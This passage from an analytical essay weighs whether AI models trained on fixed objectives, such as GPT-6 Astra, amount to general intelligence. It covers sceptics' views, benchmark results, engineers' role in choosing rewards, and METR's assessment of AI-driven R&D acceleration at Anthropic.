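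Someone can accept all this without believing that general intelligence has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks people may look back on Astra as the model with which it arrived. In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed that Astra is a general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. That month, LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

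The poor results on judgement and real research support the sceptics' view. So does the harness gap, because a system that needs special software to remember its own reasoning is less self-sufficient than a person. The game results count against the sceptics, because the models had to discover the goal as well as reach it. Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires competence at everything people do can reasonably say that these systems are not yet general, while accepting that they do far more than recall memorised answers.

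LeCun's criticism is also much narrower than the objection, since the self-supervised learning he recommends has a fixed objective too. If he is right, engineers have chosen the wrong data or the wrong kind of network, and a better choice might still work.

Current weaknesses may not last. The best score on the games rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months on the standard harness. Judgement could improve more slowly, because engineers can't easily reward it with a program that checks answers. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on that other work to remain hard to establish. ARC Prize plans to release a new test in early 2027 that will require original ideas, and good results on it would weaken the sceptics' case.

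### Does a series of chosen objectives count as fixed?

On a third reading, engineers deserve much of the credit. They decide what text to train on, which tasks to reward and what tools the model can use. After each round of training, they check what the model still does badly and change the data or the reward. The objective is fixed during a training run, but engineers keep replacing it between runs. On this view, human judgement supplies the direction that the objector says is missing.

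According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists say people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, although models helped carry them out. Some who worked on initial training said they had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

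OpenAI's agents are also weakest at some of the work that matters most to this question. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. These environments contain the tasks and rewards a new model learns from, so people still do much of the work of turning a vague aim into something training can optimise.

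At Anthropic, too, people remain in charge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an 11-week investigation by METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, chiefly to researchers using models as assistants, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

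Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The doubling is also in scores on well-specified tests, so it is weak evidence of whether judgement is improving at the same rate.

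Whether the objective still counts as fixed depends on how much of the development process counts as the search. Within a single training run, the objective is fixed in the objection's sense. But there is no single objective across the whole history of a company's models, because engineers judge each model by many tests, by what customers will pay for and by their own sense of what is missing, and these standards change as the models do.

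It also matters how much the engineers contribute. The code for one reward might take up 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and engineers may write a great many of these, along with worked solutions that show a network steps it could hardly have found alone. If they only picked the best of 1,000 finished models, their choice would supply at most about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is negligible beside what a model learns from its data.

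Even so, engineers don't program these abilities directly. Nobody at OpenAI worked out the rules of ARC Prize's unpublished games for Astra, and nobody who set up its training needed to know how to solve the FrontierMath problems. The engineers' choices made training more likely to find general methods, but gradient descent still had to find them. Human children also depend on parents, teachers and books, and people don't conclude that children lack intelligence of their own.

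The third reading therefore corrects the usual account of how these systems arose more than it defends the objection. An objector can still say that no single, unchanging objective has produced abilities this broad. This claim is much weaker than the original, because it allows that a series of well-chosen fixed objectives could succeed.

Models may eventually take over choosing tasks and rewards. If a program selected each new task and reward by a fixed rule, the whole process would again be a search under that rule, as self-play is in Go, and its success would count against even the weaker claim. If the models instead changed their own standards of success, the process would no longer have a fixed objective, and its success would not show what a fixed objective can achieve.
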